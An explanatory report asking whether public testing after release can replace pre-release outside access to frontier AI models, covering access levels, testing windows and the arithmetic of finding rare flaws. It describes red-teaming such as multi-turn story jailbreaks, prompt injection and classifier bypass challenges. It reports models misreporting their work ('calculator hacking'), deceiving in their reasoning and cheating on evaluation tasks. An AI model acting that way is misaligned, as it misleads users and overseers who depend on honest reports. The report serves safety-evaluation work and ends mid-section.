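# Can outside testing after release replace independent access to AI models before release?

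## The two stages of outside testing and the question of substitution

Outside testing is the examination of an AI model by people who do not work for the company that built it. Most of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop. Outside testers measure what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a company's network or help a novice make a biological weapon. They also look for ways around its protections and watch how it behaves when it works on its own. Before release, a few evaluators examine the model with the developer's permission, usually for some days or weeks. After release, anyone who can use the model can probe it for as long as it stays available.

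The first stage is pre-release access, which lets outsiders test a model before its release, on terms that the developer sets or a rule requires. This practice is recent. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) traces the company's support for it to GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers still grant this access largely voluntarily, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists staff time, the risk of leaked secrets and possible launch delays as burdens on developers. The second stage, testing after release, needs no special permission and draws on far more people. If it could replace pre-release access, there would be little reason to accept those burdens.

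### From training to release

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, can serve as the example. Anthropic first trained it on a very large body of text, then trained it further to act as an assistant. At various points during training, engineers saved the state of the model as a checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a "snapshot". A developer can test a checkpoint long before training ends.

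Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests, distinguishes the final release candidate from earlier checkpoints, some with safety training and others "helpful-only". Helpful-only versions lack refusal training and answer harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, so testers use them to learn what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The public gets a model safeguarded by refusal training, filters that screen prompts and answers, and monitoring of what users do. Anthropic's staff saw that some checkpoints of Opus 4.6 did better on questions about weapons and others on hacking or autonomous work, and they credited the model with the best scores that any checkpoint had reached. Somebody who can test only the final version cannot make that comparison.

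Before a developer releases a model to the public, its own staff usually work with it, a stage called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says this stage usually lasts weeks or months. It notes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking ability, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement.

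Outside testers tend to get access late in this sequence. Until recently they often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 for evaluation on 24 January and another on 26 January, twelve and ten days before the launch, according to system card dates cited in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Developers differ on whether they finish external testing before deploying a model internally. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, recorded that OpenAI finished its external tests of GPT-5 after broad internal deployment, while xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai reported finishing theirs beforehand.

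A few outsiders now have access that is not tied to a planned release. METR, a nonprofit that specialises in evaluating frontier models, had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

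A model is released when it becomes available to people outside the company and its chosen partners. A released model can be hosted, which means it runs on the developer's servers and the developer can change it or switch it off. It can also be open-weight, which means anyone may download, copy and modify the trained parameters. Giving access only to selected customers is not release, and the same model can be released in one product and restricted in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical parameters. Fable 5.1 went to the general public with strict safeguards on biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 went to vetted users with looser safeguards.

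### Contracted evaluators and unaffiliated testers

A contracted evaluator is an outside person or body that tests under an agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid. An unaffiliated tester has no agreement beyond the public terms of use. One organisation can play both roles. METR takes no payment from developers but counts as contracted whenever a developer gives it early access on agreed terms. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its fifteen model evaluation reports since March 2023. Twelve came out of partnerships with developers, and the other three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, involved no company.

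Work under contract takes several forms. OpenAI has outside laboratories run their own tests on early checkpoints, and it invites subject experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only version and score how much the answers would help a novice. Sometimes evaluators review the developer's method instead of testing the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned it towards dangerous abilities to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated this experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks explaining the procedure and results to outside reviewers, and changed the procedure on their advice.

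Few outside testers get access to models before release. The Future of Life Institute names nine for GPT-5, including the British and American government institutes and a team at Microsoft, which has a stake in the results as OpenAI's largest investor. Testing of public products is much more common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments already rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and calls the results valuable but insufficient.

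| | Contracted evaluators | Unaffiliated testers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A handful of organisations per model; nine for GPT-5 | Anyone who accepts the terms of use or downloads the parameters |
| Time | Usually days to a few weeks | As long as the model stays available |
| Depth of access | Prompts and answers, often with filters off or with a helpful-only version; occasionally more | Hosted model: the public product, with safeguards and usage limits. Open-weight model: all the parameters |
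| Information received | Some non-public material, such as raw reasoning, internal results and answers to questions, under a duty of confidence | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Timing | Before release, often in the last weeks, when findings can still affect the launch | After release, when findings can lead to repairs, tighter safeguards or withdrawal |

Two cases from 2026 show how much the depth of access can differ. In June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers) and replies to a questionnaire about risk. METR received all of this under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the resulting report. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the difficulties that independent organisations had when they tested Claude Fable 5 after its release.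 Anthropic's filters refused some of their test prompts and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the testers could not readily tell which model they had measured. Some testers withheld their best questions because the terms of use let Anthropic keep prompts for 30 days.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three depths. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. The term is a little misleading, because this access can also include checkpoints, a helpful-only version and permission to switch off the filters, though not the model's internals. Grey-box access covers some of the internals. The evaluator may fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the evaluator chooses) and read its log-probabilities, which express how likely the model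 was to produce each piece of text. White-box access also lets the evaluator read and change the activations (the values that pass through the network as it processes a prompt) and the gradients (which show how the output would shift if those values or the parameters changed).

Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. A black-box evaluator who draws n answers has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of seeing it at least once, and needs roughly 3,000 draws to raise that chance to 95%. An evaluator who has deeper access, to log-probabilities, can calculate how likely a particular answer is from far fewer queries. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that refusal training hides. In the studies that Charnock and colleagues review, white-box methods have uncovered dangerous capabilities that testing with prompts alone missed. Deeper access also carries a risk, since an evaluator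 who can read activations and gradients can begin to reconstruct the model.

Access to the model is of limited use without information about it and time to work. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine all three into access levels:

- Access Level 1 joins black-box access to minimal information, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, a list of its safeguards and bare assertions about internal test results. They think it suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.
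- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the responses of the filters and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own evaluations. It suits models with a significant jump in capability.
- Access Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data. It suits step changes in capability, and cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

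The first two levels assume at least 20 business days, which the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and the third assumes more. Charnock and colleagues think developers could achieve Level 2 today. As far as they could establish in January 2026, no outsiders had yet done white-box testing of a closed model.

Open-weight release gives outside testers deeper access to a model than contracted evaluators normally get to a hosted one, which reverses the usual order. Anyone with enough hardware can inspect activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model at will, but they still lack the developer's internal reports and the details of the training data.

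### How long evaluators get

Actual windows are much shorter than 20 business days. The table below lists examples miclchen gathered from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the first search and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual entries may contain errors. The last row comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relies on Financial Times reporting. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

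| Model and launch date | Evaluator | Window before launch |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (15 days by OpenAI's account) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Under 1 week |
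| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None |

GPT-5's testing window is the best documented of the longer ones. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI reported a window of more than two and at most three weeks, which agrees with METR's figure. Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported over five weeks for Grok-4. Neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot confirm these figures.

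The entries cover different evaluators and models, and many developers disclose no duration, so they do not establish an industry trend. But the direction since late 2025 is clear enough for UK AISI and Anthropic alone. Mythos 5.1 did have some outside testing, since Anthropic reports that METR examined it.

How useful a testing window is depends on how long the tests take. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* divides the institute's testing into tiers. Light, automated tests run within a few days, but checking and writing up the results brings the total to one or two weeks. Standard testing, in which staff look for the best ways to draw out a model's abilities and develop new attacks, takes another week or two. The most thorough tier, which includes full expert probing and sometimes trials of how much the model helps real people, can take several weeks. Three working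 days therefore allow little beyond running the lightest tests. Apollo similarly judged that new experiments on Opus 4.6 would have taken a significant amount of time, and it declined to give any formal assessment.

Testers are limited by computing access and money as well as time. They told Axios in July 2026 that some testing windows had shrunk from weeks to days, and that several testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which they quickly reach. The cap makes rare behaviours harder to measure, because an evaluator who needs 3,000 samples for each of several hundred questions may run out of quota before running out of days. Harder tests also use more computing power, and good test material can be expensive. When a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a tougher hacking test built on unpublished software vulnerabilities, the company found that one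 such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

### What the testing is for

Whether one kind of testing can replace another depends on the job, and outside testing has at least five.

The most familiar purpose is finding flaws. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of a model that allows someone to violate its safety, security or use policies, such as a phrasing that gets a forbidden answer past the filters. UK AISI gives the example of developers who strengthen their safeguards after feedback on a specific attack. For this purpose, it matters little who finds the flaw, as long as the developer hears of it in time.

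Testing can also help a developer decide whether to launch a model, when, and with which safeguards. Anthropic states that input from external evaluators contributes to its launch decisions. Even excellent results can't inform such a decision if they arrive after it can no longer be changed.

Outside testers can also check the developer's claims. Brundage and colleagues center their proposal on this task, defining frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist of questions that METR put to OpenAI for its GPT-5 evaluation. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such checks need the developer's cooperation, whether they take place before or after release.

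Outside testing also informs the public, which here includes governments, customers and other researchers. Contracted evaluators know more than unaffiliated testers, but the developer has a say in the terms on which they publish, while unaffiliated testers can mostly say what they like.

Lastly, the prospect of testing gives the developer a reason to take care. UK AISI regards independent evaluation as a critical part of encouraging developers' best efforts, even though the science is still too immature to certify a model as safe. Testing after release can influence what a developer does before release, because a developer who expects thousands of people to attack a model in its first week has reason to fix it beforehand. The strength of this incentive depends on how likely someone is to find a flaw and how much the discovery would harm the company.

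UK AISI also names progress in the science of evaluation as a benefit, but both stages of testing contribute to it, so this benefit does little to distinguish them.

### What substitution means

In economics, two goods are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. The same test works here. Take one purpose and one kind of risk, and let V(b, a) be how well outside testing serves that purpose when evaluators do an amount b of testing with pre-release access and testers do an amount a after release. The worth of the pre-release access is the difference it makes:

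W(a) = V(b, a) − V(0, a)

The two kinds of testing are substitutes for that purpose and that risk if W(a) falls as a rises, and complements if W(a) rises. Substitution is full when some attainable amount of testing after release brings W(a) to zero for every purpose and every risk, so that nobody would lose anything by abolishing pre-release access. It is partial when W(a) is above zero but smaller than W(0), the worth of pre-release access with no later testing. Substitution can also be limited to some risks, for example if W(a) reaches zero for offensive language but stays large for help with biological weapons.

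Testing after release can find more flaws than pre-release access would and still be only a partial substitute for it. Suppose a model has ten flaws. Contracted evaluators would find four of them before release, and outside testers find eight afterward, including three of those four. If we count the flaws that somebody eventually finds, pre-release access would be worth four if nobody tested later, but the later testing reduces that to one. If the outside testers had found all ten, W(a) would be zero on this count. But the count ignores when flaws are found. If V measures harm avoided, the value of pre-release access also includes preventing any damage people did in the meantime with the four flaws that evaluators could have reported before launch.

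Testing at one stage can also make testing at the other more useful. UK AISI tests models after release partly to create a baseline for comparing new ones. This makes each pre-release result more informative, because evaluators know how earlier models behaved in public use. Unaffiliated testers, in turn, can use a published pre-release report to decide what to investigate.

The answer also depends on what b stands for. Later testing might easily make up for three working days with a capped connection, but it would have far more to make up for if evaluators had the access and time of Level 3. If later testing can replace only the thinnest pre-release access, that is as much a reason to improve the access as to drop it. Even fairly deep access can leave many questions unanswered. METR tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, but the model cheated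 so often that the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement and warned readers against treating its evaluation as robust formal oversight. Pre-release access may therefore be worth less in practice than its depth suggests, in which case a replacement would have less to make up for.

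Two imagined cases test the definition at its extremes. In the first, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it within a minute, and somebody always reports a flaw before anyone has done harm with it. Outside testing then fully substitutes for early access as a way to find flaws. The release decision also loses most of its importance, because a launch that the developer can fully reverse is only another trial. The public learns what it needs from open testing. The company might become more careless, since a failed launch would do it little harm, but by assumption nobody suffers as a result. Prompting the public product still cannot confirm a claim that the company's helpful-only version is unable to design a pathogen, or that nobody has stolen the parameters. Even under the most favorable assumptions, then, substitution is not quite full, and it depends heavily on people finding flaws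 before they cause harm and on withdrawal undoing the release. Developers do withdraw hosted models, as Anthropic did with its latest Claude models at one point in 2026, but they cannot withdraw an open-weight model.

In the other case, the developer uses the model internally and never releases it. Here a is zero, so W(a) equals W(0) and testing after release contributes nothing, however many capable people want to take part. The risk remains because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm without ever reaching an external product. Claude Mythos Preview came close to this case for a time. Anthropic decided against general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, R&D World reported, and the European Commission met the company at least three times without securing access. Anthropic did give the model to a limited group of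 cyber defenders and providers of critical software while it worked on safeguards strong enough for a wider release. Everyone else had to wait for a later version with those safeguards.

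## Why many testers should find more than a few

A few hundred contracted evaluators may try a model before launch, and then hundreds of millions of people use it. The case for relying on the second group has four premises:

1. A frontier model has many flaws, and most of them appear rarely.
2. The chance of meeting a rare flaw grows with the number and variety of attempts.
3. The public makes far more attempts than any hired team, and more varied ones.
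4. Enough of the people who meet a flaw recognise it and report it.

If all four hold, outsiders find more flaws after release than before it, and W(a) falls as public testing grows, at least if V counts the flaws somebody eventually finds and ignores the harm done in the meantime.

### How likely testers are to meet a rare flaw

The calculation for a dangerous answer that comes up once in a thousand tries works for any flaw. If p is the chance that one conversation brings the flaw out, the chance that at least one of n conversations does so is

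1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small p, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np), so the chance of seeing the flaw depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of appearances. That chance is 63% when np is 1 and 95% when np is 3.

The testing of GPT-5 provides realistic numbers for the formula. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quoted the model's system card as reporting more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers. The version of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) now online reports more than 5,000 hours by the same number of people. The larger figure, which favours the contracted side, gives 90,000 conversations if we assume ten an hour. A flaw that appears once in 100,000 conversations would then have a 59% chance of turning up, and one that appears once in 10 million would have a 0.9% chance.

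If the public has 100 million conversations a day, the rarer flaw would appear about ten times a day. The actual number of conversations is probably higher. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, from the United Nations University, reports that people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, which would be over 25 messages per conversation if there were only 100 million conversations.

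| Conversations | Flaw appearing once in 100,000 | Flaw appearing once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5,000 tester hours) | 39% | 0.5% |
| 90,000 (9,000 tester hours) | 59% | 0.9% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 million (one day of public use) | Practically certain | Over 99.9% |

A flaw can appear without anyone reporting it. Suppose one appearance in 1,000 leads to a report. The first report of the rarer flaw then takes 1,000 appearances on average, or about 100 days. There is still a 37% chance that nobody has reported the flaw by day 100, and a 5% chance that nobody has by day 300.

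This is slow, but it compares well with the contracted testing. If hired testers report every appearance they encounter and the public reports one in 1,000, then 100 million public conversations would yield about as many reports as 100,000 contracted ones. Each day of public use would yield slightly more reports than the whole campaign before release. Even if the public reported only one appearance in 400,000, it would catch up within about a year.

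A low reporting rate alone therefore does little to weaken the argument. The assumption that p is the same for both groups is a much bigger weakness. A flaw that appears once in 10 million ordinary conversations might appear once in a hundred when a virologist looks for it, or about 900 times in 90,000 such conversations.

### What reliability theory predicts

Reliability-growth theory, which software engineers used long before chatbots, describes how a program's failure rate falls as people test it and repair what they find. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the theory to security in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He mainly asked whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more, and concluded that under the theory's standard assumptions it helps them equally.

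Testers find the commonest bugs first. After ten minutes they might hit a bug that shows up every ten minutes or so, and after half an hour one that shows up every 42 minutes. If bug i appears at rate Eᵢ, it survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−Eᵢt), so any single bug soon becomes unlikely to survive. But the bugs that do survive are the rare ones, which take longer and longer to find. Across a large number of bugs, the program's failure rate after t hours comes out at roughly

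K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Halving the failure rate takes twice the total testing. Who did the testing matters only through the number of effective hours they contributed, which is why a large enough crowd comes to dominate.

Anderson considered a commercial product that dozens of employees test for months with the source code, before tens of thousands of beta testers try it without the code. He argued that even if bugs were 100 times harder to find without the code, the beta testers' effort would soon far outweigh the employees'. He cited an estimate that bugs are between 3 and 5 times harder to find without the code in mature systems.

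The same reasoning applies to GPT-5. At ten conversations an hour, a day of public use comes to 10 million hours. If somebody reports only one in 1,000 appearances of a flaw, that falls to 10,000 effective hours. If the public's more limited access makes flaws another 100 times harder to find, it falls to 100 hours a day, and the public needs 90 days to match the 9,000 contracted hours. With λ at 5, it needs less than five days.

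This assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson expected real systems to depart from these assumptions, and he gave an example. Windows and the free operating system GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported security vulnerabilities a year, even though Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so, on user numbers alone, should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He inferred that GNU/Linux made up the difference because its code was better to begin with or its users were better at finding and reporting bugs.

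Even after testers find many flaws, many more may remain. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours. Testers who put in a million hours would find roughly 1,000 bugs, and an attacker would still need only about 1,000 hours to find one they had missed. If a model's flaws are this numerous and individually this rare, the public can find a thousand times as many as the contracted evaluators and still leave the model hardly any safer.

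### Whether the public's attempts are varied enough

A million attempts are worth little if they are all alike. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, give a version of the discovery formula that allows for differences between prompts. They call the chance that a given prompt produces a behaviour its elicitation probability. For n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

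1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to bring out the behaviour. If a prompt has a one in 10 million chance of bringing it out, sending that prompt a million times gives a 9.5% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Sending a new prompt that works half the time gives a 50% chance on the first try. An extra tester is therefore most useful when they try something nobody else has tried.

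Raymond (1997) made the best-known argument for using many testers in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay on how volunteers built the operating system Linux. He wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", because each additional user stresses the program in a different way, which raises the chance that somebody has the right tools and habits of mind for a given bug. Anderson reported a similar effect on a small scale. One person may test a program until it seems very reliable, and a second tester then quickly finds more bugs.

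Linux is an imperfect comparison for a chatbot, though. Its users could read the source code, and Raymond noted that its contributors had selected themselves. They cared enough to learn how the program worked, look for a solution and produce a plausible fix. Most users of a hosted model have done none of this and can see only its answers. People who download an open-weight model are closer to Raymond's volunteers, but they get billions of numbers instead of readable code.

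The first days of GPT-5 show how much test results can depend on who does the testing. Before release, Microsoft's red team (a group that attacks a system to find its flaws) ran almost a million automated conversations with the model, and more than 70 experts tested it manually. The team judged the model's safety profile to be among the strongest of any OpenAI model. CyberScoop reported that within five days of the launch, the security company SPLX had run about 1,000 attack scenarios and called the default version nearly unusable for businesses. Another company, NeuralTrust, got harmful output by steering the model through a story over several turns, without making an openly malicious request.

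Both companies work in AI security and have a commercial interest in alarming results. SPLX also scored things that Microsoft's team had not set out to measure, such as whether the model stuck to a company's business, and the model's scores improved a lot once the testers gave it better instructions. Still, about 1,000 attempts of a new kind exposed a weakness that nearly a million others had not. Two small specialist companies did this, so the result supports the argument from variety better than the argument from sheer numbers.

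Most people who use a model are not trying to make it fail. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that nearly 80% were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, while programming made up a relatively small share. Hundreds of millions more requests for recipes and cover letters add little to what testers know about hacking or biology. People who probe a model for fun have reason to prefer failures that make a good story, such as a silly answer, over failures that are harder to share, such as a slightly wrong drug dose.

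Anderson thought the attention a component gets matters more than its availability. How far people can trust it depends on how much scrutiny it actually receives, and volunteers generally work on the failures that irritate them. He doubted that they would study the Linux drivers for smartcards as closely as a hostile government might. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs received little outside attention for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed.

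Defenders of public testing can reply that if even one public conversation in 10,000 is a serious attempt to find a flaw, there are 10,000 such attempts a day, which pass the whole contracted total in nine days. Large communities also include people willing to take on almost any task, a point Anderson credited to the legal scholar Yochai Benkler. Motivation can also make up for a lack of pay. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally put considerable energy into breaking the system. Anderson thought evaluators paid by the vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release.

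This reply seems right for flaws that a determined amateur can look for. It is weaker for subjects that few people know well enough to explore, and weaker still for flaws that nobody can detect from the model's answer.

### Flaws that users do not notice or report

GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search, a behaviour OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this was the most common misaligned behaviour in the deployments it covers. But a user who got the right number had little reason to suspect anything, let alone report it.

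Some deception leaves even less trace in the answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI used an automated monitor to check the chain of thought in a large set of typical conversations, and it flagged deception in about 2.1% of the responses. Some of these cases were minor, and about a fifth of the monitor's flags were wrong when OpenAI tested it on labelled examples. Public use involves more than enough attempts for a behaviour near this rate to appear often. But the public can't see the raw chain of thought, and without it users may be unable to tell that the model misrepresented what it had done.

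People also miss ordinary factual errors. OpenAI compared its automated fact-checker with human checkers on the same claims, and the two agreed 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, a manual review found that the automated checker tended to catch more real errors. If people checking individual claims miss errors, someone reading quickly for an answer will miss more.

Users do notice some errors, and their complaints can be useful. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) consists of conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual mistakes. Such a collection would be hard for a small team to invent, but it is limited to mistakes that users can spot. A new model can therefore do better on the test without making fewer of the mistakes users miss.

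Developers then have to sort the reports. Even trained testers report many minor findings. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks testing prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page or email for the model to obey. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. A less trained crowd would presumably report a larger share of minor findings, and many people would report the same thing.

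Raymond thought duplicated work was almost never a problem for Linux, because new versions came out so often that fixes spread before many people could find the same bug. A developer that quickly updates the filters on a hosted model could get some of the same benefit. Duplicate reports also show which flaws people meet most often. They are wasteful mainly when a company needs many of them before it acts. Anderson cited a study of IBM's mainframe software in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. If the rare flaw in the earlier example were reported once every 100 days, the eighth report would take more than two years to arrive. Better reporting channels can shorten that wait, but they can't help with flaws that nobody recognises.

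### Dangers that take expertise to judge

In biology, chemistry and attack planning, testers have to find answers that the model should have refused, and somebody has to judge whether those answers are correct and would help a person do harm. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) accordingly describes choosing testers to suit the subjects a campaign will cover. For GPT-5's tests on violent attacks, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. They compared its answers with those of an older model, o3, without knowing which was which, and rated how useful the information would be for the attack they had in mind. They judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time.

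Laypeople could not have made those ratings reliably, and in virology many experts would struggle too. The GPT-5 tests included 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert scored 22.1% on them, and every model that OpenAI tested scored higher. Giving such questions to a crowd would also make them unreliable as a test, because later models may have seen the answers in training. It would also point malicious readers to the steps that are hardest to get right.

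But lay testers and experts can divide the work. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told Raymond that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder. A layperson can tell when a trick gets a model to discuss a harmless topic it is supposed to refuse. A few experts can then try the same trick on dangerous questions in private, so the lay testers need no hazardous material.

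This works for weaknesses in safeguards that are the same across subjects. It may fail where a developer has added extra filters for biology, because a trick that gets past the ordinary safeguards may not get past those filters. It also doesn't measure what the model knows, because that requires experts with access to a helpful-only version. If no public trick works, testers see only refusals, and adding more testers won't help show what the model knows.

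### What automation adds to a small team

The public is no longer the only source of large numbers of test conversations. If Microsoft's automated conversations are rounded up to a million, they were almost certain to reveal a flaw that appears once in 100,000 conversations and had a 9.5% chance of revealing one that appears once in 10 million. Thirty million conversations would raise the chance of finding the rarer flaw to 95%. A team with enough computing power could run that many, but conversations generated by one set of tools would probably miss the same kinds of flaws.

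Jones and colleagues offer a way to learn about rare behaviours without running every attempt. They measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small sample, then use the highest values to estimate how high the probabilities would go in a larger one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1% of prompts have at least a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the top 0.1% at least a one in 10⁴ chance. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent falls to about 2.7 for the best prompt in 10,000 and to 1.8 for the best in 100,000. That last prompt would produce a dangerous answer about once in 60 tries, far more often than any prompt in the original sample.

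To test the method, the researchers had a helpful-only version of a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the share was 72%, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

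Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousand times their sample size. From 90,000 contracted conversations, that would extend to 90 million, or nearly a day of public use in the example above. But they drew the small and large samples from the same source, while public users find new things to do with a new model. And unlike real attackers, their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. The method therefore makes up for having fewer conversations than the public better than it makes up for having less varied ones.

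It also works best with log-probabilities, which most of the experiments used. Without them, an evaluator has to send each prompt perhaps a hundred times to estimate how often it works. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a complementary technique that searches a model's activations for rare behaviours, and proposes using the resulting estimates in such forecasts. A contracted evaluator can use this technique before release only if the developer grants white-box access.

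OpenAI has also found a way to capture some of the public's variety before release. It takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details and the last answer, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then count how often bad behaviour occurs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4 and earlier releases, they asked whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, and compared the simulation with a set of deliberately difficult prompts. In the 13 comparable cases where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. The simulation would also have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release,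 without relying on a user to notice it.

The simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI still relies on targeted attacks to find the rarest and most serious failures. OpenAI also acknowledges that developers usually cannot share private conversations with outside evaluators. Estimates based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is close enough to be useful to a small outside team if it can get the unreleased model and enough computing power.

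Even predictions based on private data can be wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error apparently came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They could measure the error because they ran the same graders on real conversations after the launch, and developers can use such comparisons to correct their tests before the next launch.

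## What comparisons of crowds and hired testers show

There are arithmetical reasons to expect a crowd to find more flaws than a small team, but only a trial can show whether it does. A fair trial would give both groups the same model with the same safeguards, the same goal and the same number of hours. Weaker safeguards would make a group look more skilled than it is, and a group that must get one forbidden answer will succeed sooner than one that must get ten. Prizes and feedback would have to match too, because both affect how hard and how well people work. The organisers would then count distinct flaws, since one flaw can produce thousands of successful attempts.

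Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares a crowd with hired testers while keeping the safeguards and the goal the same. In the closest case, both differed between the groups. Most other tests had no hired group.

### Two trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic twice challenged outsiders to find a universal bypass, a single approach that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions.

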